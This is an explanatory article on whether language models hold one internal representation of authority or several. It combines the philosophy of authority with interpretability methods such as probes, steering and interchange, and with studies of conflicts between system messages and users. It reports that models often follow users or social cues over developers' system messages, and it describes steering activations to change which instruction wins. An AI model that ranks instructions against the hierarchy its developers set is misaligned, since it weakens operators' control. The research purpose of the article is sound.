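# Do language models represent authority as one concept or as many?

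## What would it mean for a model to have one concept of authority?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that continue text. Much of the text they receive carries some claim to authority, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot, a doctor's opinion pasted into a question, or a boss's words in a short story. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to ask how models represent authority. A model might use one representation (roughly, one pattern in its internal numbers) in all these cases, or several that are largely unrelated. Most of the direct evidence dates from late 2025 and 2026 and comes from fairly small models whose parameters anyone can download.

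Three prompts illustrate the question. In the first, a developer has given a chatbot a system message with one rule, which is to reply only in French. A system message is a block of text that comes before the conversation and that users normally never see. The user then writes, "Please answer in English." Whichever language the model picks, it puts one party's instruction above the other's.

The second prompt is a quiz question about which vitamin people with scurvy lack. On its own, the model correctly answers vitamin C. Suppose someone then adds a line to the prompt saying that a physician with twenty years of practice thinks it is vitamin D. The model may keep its answer or switch.

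The third is a story. A warehouse manager tells a clerk to stay until the stock count is done. The clerk puts down the scanner and goes home. Did the clerk do anything wrong?

A model might have no single internal unit that responds to all three cases, even though most readers would call them all authority. The French rule could take precedence because training taught the model to favor instructions in that part of the prompt. The physician's hint could influence the answer because physicians are usually right about vitamins in the text the model learned from. The story of the clerk's walkout might require only ordinary knowledge of workplaces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. On that definition,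 a model has one concept of authority only if the same unit appears in all three cases. The survey adds that a network's concepts need not match any category people have a word for. So a model could have a reusable unit that covers, say, system messages and legal prose but leaves out physicians.

### Authority over belief and authority over action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a doctor, whose judgment about a diagnosis is a reason to believe it, from a manager or legislature, whose directives are reasons to act. Philosophers call the doctor a theoretical (or epistemic) authority and the legislature a practical one. Theoretical authority, or authority over belief, is the weight a claim gets because of who makes it. Practical authority, or authority over action, is the standing to give instructions that others ought to follow. The physician's hint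 is an example of authority over belief, while the French rule and the warehouse manager are examples of authority over action.

McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, calls the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of practical authority the standard contemporary one. On this account, an authority stands between people and the reasons that already apply to them, and issues directives meant to reflect and replace those reasons. Raz calls this replacement pre-emption, and it has two parts. A directive gives a reason to act that depends only on who issued it, not on what it requires. It also gives a second-order reason, which is a reason to leave certain other considerations out of the decision, whereas an ordinary reason would only outweigh them.

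Suppose the clerk thinks it would be more efficient to finish the count tomorrow. If the manager has authority over the working day, the clerk should not act on that thought after receiving the order, even if the thought is correct. But the manager's authority has a limited scope, so the order does not stop the clerk from acting on the fact that the warehouse is on fire. The French rule works the same way. Nothing about French makes it the right language for the reply, and a rule requiring Spanish would have bound the chatbot just as much.

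### Powers, duties and permissions

An order changes something. Before the manager spoke, the clerk was free to go home at five, and afterwards the clerk was not. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) supplied the vocabulary for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the four elements into which Hohfeld broke down rights:

- A person has a *privilege* to do something if they have no duty not to do it.
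- A person has a *claim* on someone else if that other person owes them a duty.
- A *power* is the ability to alter one's own or another's privileges, claims, powers and immunities.
- An *immunity* is protection from someone else's doing so, because they lack the power.

A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck exercises a power. The order creates a duty to scrub and cancels the midshipman's privilege of not scrubbing. Powers can also create permissions, as when a householder invites a neighbour in and waives the claim that the neighbour stay out. Some powers act on other powers, such as an admiral's power to relieve the captain of command. Hohfeld dealt only with legal relations, as Nascimento (2025) points out, but later writers extended the idea to moral and other norms. They use the term *normative power* for the ability to change what others may or must do.

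This fits chatbots rather well. The developer's rule places a duty on the model to reply in French. If the system message goes on to say that users may choose another language, the developer has handed the user a power. If it doesn't, the user has no way to lift the rule, and the developer has an immunity against the user. Role rank, the order of precedence that usually runs from system message to user to the output of tools, amounts to a distribution of powers and immunities. (That describes the arrangement developers intend. Whether a model can literally owe anyone a duty is another matter.)

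Authority over action is the ability to change *deontic* facts, which are facts about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A model could still represent authority separately from those facts. Someone can know that smoking is forbidden in a building without knowing who forbade it, and a network could likewise track what the rules are without tracking whose rules they are.

Philosophers dispute whether an expert exercises a power of this kind. Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that the same normative power covers both cases, so an authority can give people pre-emptive reasons to believe just as it can give them pre-emptive reasons to act. McMyler agrees that authority over belief exists and closely parallels authority over action, but doubts that this account captures it. One of McMyler's objections uses the example of a neighbour who is good at gardening. I may copy the neighbour's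 methods because I trust them more than my own, but I am not obeying, because the neighbour has not told me to do anything. Exercising a power requires an act, such as giving an order, and merely holding a belief is not such an act. McMyler finds the parallel more plausible when the expert *tells* someone that something is so, as the physician does in the quiz prompt, but even then has trouble seeing how there could be second-order reasons for belief of the kind Raz described for action.

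Star and Delmas start from a more deflationary position in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*. They treat practical authority as simply the kind of normative authority that concerns action, alongside another kind that concerns belief. None of these arguments is evidence about neural networks, but they do mean that "one concept" is not the obvious default and that "many" is not a sign that a model has misunderstood the word. Scholars of authority disagree about how much its two main kinds have in common, and a model that learned from human writing could have acquired either one concept or many.

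### Authority as a topic and authority as a standing

Apart from the distinction between belief and action, the clerk story and the French rule differ in who is being directed. In the story, the manager has authority over the clerk, but nobody has authority over the model, which only has to understand what happened. With the French rule, someone is trying to direct the model itself. A text can be *about* authority, or its source can *have* authority with the model, and either can happen without the other. For example, a system message that reads "reply only in French" doesn't mention authority.

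Crossing this distinction with the earlier one gives four kinds of case:

| | Authority as a topic | Authority as a standing |
|---|---|---|
| Over belief | A story in which a patient ignores a doctor's diagnosis | A physician's hint on a question the model has to answer |
| Over action | The clerk who walks out on the manager | The developer's rule against the user's request |

"Standing" here means only that the model treats the source as having authority. Political philosophers make a similar distinction for states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state is a *de facto* authority if its subjects generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule, whether or not it does. Experiments on a model can reveal something like de facto authority. They can show that the model gives weight to the developer's rule, but not whether it should.

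Deference is not enough to establish standing either. Zagzebski observes that someone in love may take a partner's request as settling what to do without treating the partner as an authority. A model that switches to vitamin D might have done so whoever suggested it, because it tends to go along with the prompt. To show that the physician has standing, an experimenter has to compare the physician's hint with an identically worded hint from someone with no special claim to be right. This test applies Raz's point about content. If authority lies in the source, then changing the source while keeping the content fixed should change the response.

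Much of the existing evidence bears on only one column of the table. If a researcher collects sentences about bosses, judges and rebels, and finds a pattern inside the model that separates respectful sentences from defiant ones, that is evidence about authority as a topic. Evidence about standing comes from recording which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The two are easy to confuse because the word "authority" covers both, but a model could have a single representation of authority as a subject of human life and still decide whose instructions to follow through an unrelated process.

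### How researchers look inside a model

Finding out whether a model has one concept of authority requires methods that work on its internal numbers. As a running example for these methods, suppose an experimenter writes each of a hundred quiz questions twice, once with a wrong hint from a physician and once with the same wrong hint from a passer-by.

A model breaks a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's **activation** at that layer. In the models discussed here, the list usually has a few thousand numbers. The experimenter might record the last token's activation at a middle layer, after the model has processed the hint and before it has produced an answer.

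Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running activation called the **residual stream**. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention components move information between tokens, so an early layer could carry the fact that the hint came from a physician to the last token, where later layers can use it.

An activation made up of four thousand numbers is a point in a space with four thousand dimensions, and a **direction** is a fixed vector in that space. Researchers call a concept linear if an activation's position along one direction tracks it. In the example, activations would lie further along some direction *d* when the source of the hint was more credible, and the dot product *d · h* would measure how far along *d* an activation *h* lies. Barez and colleagues judge this picture a useful approximation in some settings, with well-documented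 exceptions.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier used to find such a direction. The experimenter trains it on activations labelled "physician" or "passer-by", so that it learns a weight for each number in the activation, and then tests it on new questions. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the model uses it, since an activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

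**Difference of means** gets a direction without training anything. The experimenter averages the hundred physician activations, averages the hundred passer-by activations, and subtracts:

*d* = mean(*h* | physician) − mean(*h* | passer-by)

If the lists had only two numbers each, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), subtracting the second from the first would give the direction (2, 0). The two versions of each question differ only in the source, so most of the information in the activations about vitamins or scurvy cancels out.

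**Steering** tests whether a direction affects behaviour. While the model works on a passer-by prompt, the experimenter replaces its activation *h* with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. If the model then adopts the passer-by's wrong answer about as often as it adopts the physician's, the direction has some effect on behaviour, which a probe result cannot show.

All three of these methods start from labels that the experimenter chose, whereas a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each of the language model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, or SAE feature, has its own direction, and researchers infer what it stands for from the texts that activate it most. On the physician prompts, one feature might respond to medical titles and another to reported opinions. A feature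 that responded to physicians, managers and system messages alike would be more interesting. Researchers have published SAEs for several open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, so anyone can look for such a feature.

The two sets of prompts in this example differ in the word "physician", so a probe could reach perfect accuracy by detecting that word alone. It would then be detecting a medical occupation, not authority as a topic or as a standing. Much of the actual research has the same flaw.

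### The three candidate answers

Suppose an experimenter has found a direction for each of the opening prompts: *d*<sub>rank</sub> for the system message over the user, *d*<sub>expert</sub> for the physician over the passer-by, and *d*<sub>norm</sub> for the manager's order in the story. These directions might relate in three ways.

If a model has one shared representation of authority, the directions for different kinds of authority are the same apart from their length. A probe trained to distinguish physicians from passers-by would also distinguish system messages from user messages, and steering along that direction would shift the model's choice of language, its answer about scurvy and its verdict on the clerk.

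With **separate representations**, the directions for different kinds of authority are no more similar than chance would predict. People group the cases under one word, and the model may use that word fluently, but it handles each case with a different internal mechanism. A model has room for this because a space with thousands of dimensions holds an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Many researchers suspect that models use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

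**A shared core with task-specific parts.** Each direction is a sum of something common and something of its own:

*d*<sub>task</sub> = *c* + *s*<sub>task</sub>

In this candidate, *c* is the same in every task and *s* differs between tasks. A probe fitted on one task would work on the others to some extent, but less well than on the original task. The other two candidates are extremes of this one, since a very large *c* amounts to one representation and a *c* of zero amounts to several. Finding some overlap is therefore a weak result unless we also know how large the common part is and whether the model uses it. The results could also differ between the two columns of the table, with a large common part for authority as a topic and hardly any for standing.

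A model could combine a common part with a specific one by multiplying vectors as well as adding them. A plain sum does not record which concept fills which role. In an example from Zhang and McCoy (2026), *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, a model that stored 2, 1, 7 as the sum of three number vectors could not tell that sequence from 2, 7, 1. Nor could a plain sum of concepts distinguish "the manager overruled the clerk" from "the clerk overruled the manager". Zhang and McCoy propose that models bind each piece of content to a slot, such as the subject or object of a sentence, by multiplying the two vectors together, and then add up the results. This multiplication is a tensor product, written *f* ⊗ *r*, where *f* is the content and *r* is the slot. They tested the proposal on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs.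 Their reconstructions accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and for more than 90% in models built to summarise a sentence as a single vector.

They did not study authority, and their sentences are about as simple as sentences get. But if something like this binding holds more widely, it complicates the choice between the candidates. The overlap between one piece of content *f* in two different slots is

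(*f* ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub>) · (*f* ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub>) = (*f · f*)(*r*<sub>1</sub> *· r*<sub>2</sub>)

which is zero whenever the slot vectors are perpendicular, even though *f* is identical in both. A model could use the very same content for "has authority" when it places a developer above a user and when it places a manager above a clerk, and a linear probe fitted on one case could still fail completely on the other.

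## What evidence can tell one representation from several?

Suppose an experimenter has fitted one direction, *d*<sub>expert</sub>, on quiz questions with a hint from a physician or a passer-by, and another, *d*<sub>rank</sub>, on conflicts between a system message and a user. Four tests can help show whether these are one direction, two unrelated directions, or two directions with a common part. From weakest to strongest, the experimenter can measure the angle between them, test a probe fitted on one task on the other, steer the model on one task with the other task's direction, or copy naturally occurring values along the other task's direction from one prompt into another. Only the last two test whether the model's behaviour depends on a direction.

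### The angle between two directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between *d*<sub>expert</sub> and *d*<sub>rank</sub> should be near 1 if the model has a single representation of authority, near 0 if it has separate ones, and somewhere in between if separate representations share a component.

If there is a shared core, the cosine also gives its size. Scale every direction to length 1, and let *c* now be the length of the shared part, which points along a unit vector *u*. The remainder then has length √(1 − *c*²):

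*d*<sub>task</sub> = *c u* + √(1 − *c*²) *r*<sub>task</sub>

If the remainders are independent, they are nearly perpendicular to *u* and to one another. Then only the shared parts contribute to the dot product, and the cosine between two tasks is *c* × *c* = *c*². A cosine of 0.26 implies a shared part of √0.26 ≈ 0.51, about half the length of the whole direction.

So two directions can have a fairly low cosine and still have a sizeable shared part. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones on seven datasets, from trivia to school mathematics. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.4 would imply a shared part of 0.63.

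The right comparison for a cosine of 0.26 is with the cosines between directions for unrelated concepts in the same model. Random directions can be too low a baseline. Two of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 of zero, but activations don't fill their space evenly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. Unrelated directions fitted to activations like these could easily have cosines of 0.1 (1/√100) or more.

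Noise in the fitting, by contrast, lowers the cosine. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) fitted a sentiment direction separately on two halves of their topics. Across four models, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba, although probes still predicted sentiment above chance in both languages. They also give a standard correction. If the cosine between the halves is *r*, a direction fitted on all the data has a reliability of 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and two tasks with the same true direction would show a cosine equal to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With *r* = 0.4 for both tasks, that cosine is 0.57. A measured cosine of 0.26 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.26/0.57 ≈ 0.46, and to a shared part of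 0.68. The correction assumes well-behaved errors, which activations may not have. Noise may matter less for authority. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) fitted directions for a claim's authority on random, partly overlapping halves of their data and got an average cosine of 0.96.

The cosine between two directions also depends on the method used to fit them. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used three standard methods to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system message or the user. All three worked, with peak accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, but the average cosines between the directions they found for this same task ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. A low cosine between directions for two different tasks is therefore weak evidence of separate representations unless the same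 method gives a high cosine when repeated within a task.

Even clean cosines can't establish a core common to every task. Suppose the directions for three tasks all have cosines of 0.5 with one another. All three might share one component of length 0.71, or each pair might share a component that the third lacks, which would give the same cosines. Ying and colleagues found something like the second pattern for truth. Their analysis assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six kinds of truth, rather than to a universal direction or to directions for a single kind.

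An ordinary cosine also counts thousands of dimensions along which activations barely vary and which therefore hardly affect a probe's scores. In the same study, ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the receiving task, explained 98%:

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

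### Transfer of a probe

The experimenter can use the probe fitted on physicians and passers-by to score the system-message prompts, instead of comparing directions. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the model has one representation of authority, the borrowed probe should do about as well as one fitted on the system-message prompts, and if it has separate representations, the AUROC should be 0.5. Representations that differ but share a core often give an AUROC near 1 rather than an intermediate value.

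To see why, suppose the two classes in the system-message task lie 10 noise units apart along the true direction *d*. A noise unit is the standard deviation of the activations within a class, and for simplicity it is the same in every direction. The borrowed probe *p* has a cosine of only 0.3 with *d*. Along *p*, the classes are still 10 × 0.3 = 3 noise units apart. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, then

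AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A gap of 3 gives Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98. The probe points 73 degrees away from the right direction and still ranks 98% of pairs correctly.

A gap of 10 noise units is plausible. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports gaps above 20 noise units along the best direction for all 24 of its datasets. Those figures are probably inflated, because they were measured on the same data used for fitting.

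AUROC thus greatly understates how much a transferred probe loses. In the example, the gap shrinks by 70%, while AUROC falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.98. The gap can be recovered from AUROC as √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) does this for probes transferred from one language model to another. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC but only 65–79% of the gap.

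A probe's failure to transfer from one task to another doesn't establish that the representations are separate. In the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. A probe trained on one task learns whatever separates the classes in that task, which may be mostly task-specific even when a shared component exists.

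### Transfer of steering

The borrowed probe *p* classifies well despite its poor alignment with *d* because the classes are far apart. That separation doesn't help with steering, so *p* is a poor tool for it. Adding one unit of *p* to an activation moves its coordinate along *d* by only *p · d* = 0.3, so matching the effect of one unit of *d* takes a push more than three times as large. Each unit of *p* also has a component of about 0.95 perpendicular to *d*, which may disturb something else.

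If a model has one representation of authority, a direction taken from one task should steer another task as well as that task's own direction does. If it has several separate representations, the borrowed direction should do no better than an unrelated one. If the representations share a core, the effect should be proportional to the cosine between the two directions, which may make it too weak to notice at ordinary steering strengths.

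Even within one task, the best direction for reading authority can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is authority plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when authority rises, the activation moves along (1, 0). Steering with the probe would also lower the second number, which doesn't depend on authority. Difference of means would find (1, 0), which is worse for reading but better for steering.

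Sadeghi and Becker compared how well different directions detect a concept and how well they steer the model, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from a noise-cancelling probe to the plain difference of means, and compared their steering at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% as much effect as difference of means on the model's preference for true answers. For sentiment the two steered about equally well, so how much worse the probe steers depends on the concept. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings with an AUROC of 1.000,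 but steering with it cut average tool use only to 1.24, whereas difference of means cut it to 0.24.

Probes trained on several authority tasks may transfer between tasks yet fail to steer the model, for reasons unrelated to how many representations of authority it has. A study that steers with probes should therefore also try difference-of-means directions, and check that each direction steers its own task before testing it on another.

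Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a model carry out a particular task. In ten cases, the vectors steered the model even though a standard method of reading intermediate activations failed, and in five of those, every decoder the study tried failed. So the four tests are only roughly ordered, and steering is still worth testing after a probe fails.

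### Interchange of natural values

Steering along a direction might change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. The experimenter chooses the strength α, and a large enough α can push activations to values they never reach without steering.

Interchange avoids this by taking the size of the push from the model's own activations. The experimenter runs the passer-by prompt and the matching physician prompt, then gives the former the latter's value along a unit direction *v*:

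*h*′<sub>passer-by</sub> = *h*<sub>passer-by</sub> + (*v · h*<sub>physician</sub> − *v · h*<sub>passer-by</sub>) *v*

Everything perpendicular to *v* stays the same. If the model now adopts the wrong answer as often as it does for a physician, natural variation along *v* accounts for the physician's influence.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how much this test can add. They fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, then copied values between people born in different decades, to see whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the source person's. An ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest prediction error of all, but copying values along it left the error after interchange at 13.7, the same as doing nothing. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, brought it down to 7.1. The reason lies in the weight that a probe places on each principal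 direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a tiny, accidental covariance gives a huge weight to a direction along which activations hardly vary. A probe built from such directions can fit its data well but have no influence on the model.

For authority, Shih and colleagues made the swap in both directions and summarised the result as *gap closure*, the sum of the two changes divided by the original gap. Suppose the model adopts the wrong answer on 80% of physician prompts and 20% of passer-by prompts, and the swaps lower the physician rate to 60% and raise the passer-by rate to 40%. Gap closure is then (20 + 20)/60 ≈ 67%. Complete swaps in both directions would score 200%, so a gap closure of 67% means that each swap covers a third of the distance on average.

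Using a borrowed direction weakens interchange much more than it weakens steering. If the cosine between *p* and *d* is 0.3 and the classes are 10 units apart, the physician and passer-by activations differ by only 3 units along *p*. Copying that difference moves the coordinate along *d* by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, or 9% of the natural gap. The shift is this small because the cosine applies both when the experimenter reads the value and when they write it.

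The same arithmetic gives predictions for all four tests. The table assumes classes 10 noise units apart, equal noise in all directions and a model that responds in proportion to the coordinate along *d*.

| Test | One representation | Separate representations | Shared core of length 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the tasks' directions | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC of the borrowed probe | almost 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
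| Steering with the borrowed direction, relative to the task's own | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| Share of the natural gap moved by interchange along the borrowed direction | 100% | 0% | 7% |

In the last column, the probe result looks like one representation and the interchange result looks like several, though both come from the same model. Researchers who ran only the probe test would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who ran only the interchange test. If researchers could estimate the core, for instance by averaging directions from many tasks, the figures for steering and interchange along it would rise to 51% and 26%. Real models also don't respond proportionally, because an answer changes only when one option overtakes another, so a small shift may leave the answer the same.

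*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that interchange, which copies one coordinate and leaves the others in place, can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Such combinations are sometimes harmless, but they can also change what the network does. All four tests look for fixed directions, so they can miss content that a model binds to different slots by multiplication.

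### Controls

Any of these tests can succeed for reasons unrelated to authority, most commonly because the classes differ in some surface property of the prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier that used only which two instructions were in conflict, which of them was in the system message, and how each was worded. Without seeing the activations, it predicted which instruction the model followed with an accuracy of 0.80. Their best probe reached 0.97, so the activations added 17 points over this baseline, compared with 47 over guessing. Said and colleagues found a worse case, a layer where their sentiment directions agreed at 0.94 between halves but had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction separating long messages from short ones. The agreement between halves was therefore not evidence that the directions measured sentiment.

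Shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure could produce a result by itself. The experimenter assigns "physician" and "passer-by" at random, fits again and repeats the whole test. For the instruction probes, accuracy fell to 0.49–0.50, as it should with random labels. The test was less reassuring for Shih and colleagues' interchange. Adding a second direction roughly doubled the interchange's effect on new facts, but pairs of directions fitted to shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts.

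Steering and interchange experiments also need other directions for comparison, because almost any intervention changes some answers. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know", the models abstained 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had been wrong and unsure about. A random direction with the same side effect on unrelated text raised abstentions by 1 to 9 points, so only the difference between the two increases can be attributed to the concept. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds of control direction (matched for length, made by shuffling labels, and matched for side effect) and found an average gain of 0.124 for the real directions and close to zero for all three controls.

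Random directions are too easy a comparison for interchange because activations hardly vary along most of them. The two prompts therefore have nearly the same value along such a direction, and swapping those values changes almost nothing. Random swaps had almost no effect in any of the three models Shih's team tested. A covariance-matched direction is a fairer comparison because the model's activations do vary along it. Shih's team made theirs by subtracting one real activation from another and removing the component along the authority direction. The authority direction's effect was 18 times as large as that of the strongest covariance-matched direction in Qwen, but only 2.2 times as large in OLMo.

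Showing that a representation is general requires testing it on tasks that were not used to fit it. Suppose five tasks have perpendicular directions and nothing in common. The sum of the five directions has a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with each, so if the classes in each task are 10 units apart, it separates them with an AUROC above 0.99. It looks universal, but on a sixth perpendicular task it would score 0.5, which is chance. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and that probes trained on six did substantially worse on the seventh. The all-purpose truth direction of Ying and colleagues may be a sum of this kind. They suggest this could explain why steering with it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with most of the specific directions increased it.

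Finally, researchers have to read the steered text, because an automatic check can count failures as successes. At one setting, a check scored 27.6% of steered responses as following the system message, about double the unsteered rate of 13.2%, but 98.3% of the steered responses were repetition loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore counted only coherent responses, but the check can misjudge those too. In one of their examples, the system message required the present tense and the user wanted the past. The steered model switched to the future tense and told the user that they would never find a way to save money. The check scored this as following the system message because it found no past-tense verbs.

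## Does one internal signal decide whose instruction wins?

When a system message requires French and the user asks for English, a model can't obey both. It might use an internal signal for authority over action to settle this conflict, and the same signal to settle one between a CEO's instruction and an intern's. Two studies have looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Both found directions that predict which instruction the model will follow, but neither found one that works for every kind of conflict. Some of their results suggest that even conflicts between system messages and users don't all share a single direction.

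### System messages and social cues

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on pairs of requirements that no response can satisfy together, such as writing in English and writing in French, or using at least ten sentences and using fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs and tested each combination twice, switching which requirement had priority, for 1,200 prompts. Given a single requirement, the models met it 75–91% of the time. When the system message contained the priority requirement and the user message contained the conflicting one, the average rate of following only the priority requirement ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46% for the best model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message often helped, but the best result was 64%.

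Geng's team then put both requirements in the user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. In a second version, the sources were an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, and in a third, they were a large majority of experts and a minority. The table includes only responses that followed exactly one requirement and gives the share that followed the higher-ranked source.

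| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more than the system and user roles do. They suggest that models learn social hierarchies from the vast amount of human text in their first stage of training, whereas developers introduce the two roles only later.

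I would put it more narrowly, but the figures themselves do the narrowing.

Each requirement came from the CEO in half of the prompts and from the intern in the other half, so a model that ignored the titles would score 50%. Qwen scored barely above that, at 54%, and Claude, at 32%, sided with the intern more often than with the CEO. Qwen's 14% for system messages is far below 50%, so an instruction's position affects Qwen strongly, but in the opposite direction to the one developers intend. Only the majority cue worked as expected in all three models.

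Newer models follow the higher-ranked instruction much more often. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which on average followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. Overall scores, which also cover conflicts between users and tool outputs, still ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Research on internal signals has concentrated on Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely puts the system message first, so the findings may not apply to models that do.

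### Probes for four kinds of conflict

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, expanded the prompts from *Control Illusion* to 120,000. The new set covers five kinds of requirement, with thirty variations of each, in four framings: system against user, CEO against intern, *Nature* against blog, and majority against minority. Zeng labelled each of Llama-3.1-8B's responses by whether it followed the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. For each framing, Zeng trained probes to predict this label from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

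The probes' AUROC rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32, exceeding 0.89 in every framing. Zeng interprets the curves as showing that the model encodes its decision earlier and more strongly for system–user conflicts than for social ones.

The way Zeng averaged the scores could produce much of this result. A micro-averaged AUC pools all three labels for all prompts and measures the chance that a correct label scores higher than an incorrect one. Suppose the model follows the user in 80% of system–user conflicts, the system message in 7% and neither in 13%. A probe that ignored the activations and gave every prompt those three percentages as its scores would have an AUC of 0.87. If the outcomes were more even, at 50%, 40% and 10%, a probe that used those percentages would have an AUC of only 0.70. The system–user probes may therefore have done better because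 Llama's behaviour in those conflicts is so predictable.

Zeng also found that, for the outcome "followed the higher-ranked instruction", the three social probes had similar directions, while the system–user probe had cosines near or slightly below zero with all three. The pattern held in the attention output, the residual stream and the output of the MLP (the part of each layer that processes one token at a time). For the outcome "followed neither", the grouping was weaker, and the system–user probe had small positive cosines with the others.

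Taken at face value, this means that Llama has a common representation for social cues and a separate one for role rank. The common representation would also cut across the philosophers' distinction, since a CEO has authority over action and *Nature* has authority over belief. (In these prompts, though, both are sources of instructions.)

### Which instruction pushes the first word

To see how the two instructions compete, Zeng measured what each contributes to the first token of the answer. A model chooses a token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, add to these scores, and researchers can split what a head adds according to the tokens it drew on. Zeng added up the contributions from the higher-ranked instruction, *C*<sub>A</sub>, and from the lower-ranked one, *C*<sub>B</sub>, and turned them into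 shares:

*S*<sub>A</sub> = *C*<sub>A</sub> / (*C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub>)  and  *S*<sub>B</sub> = *C*<sub>B</sub> / (*C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub>)

If the shares have opposite signs, one instruction raises the chosen token's score and the other lowers it. Zeng calls this conflict detection.

| | System over user | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked instruction has at least as large a share | 6.52% | 71.01% |
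| Shares have opposite signs | 25.61% | 16.42% |
| Higher-ranked share is the positive one | 10.92% | 71.74% |

Zeng gives all three rows as percentages of all prompts, but the last row can't be, because 71.74% is larger than the 16.42% of prompts with opposite signs. The figures make sense if the last row is a percentage of the row above it. On that reading, the two instructions oppose each other more often in system–user conflicts, and the system message usually loses. The majority usually wins. The 6.52% in the first row is also close to the rate at which Llama obeys the system message.

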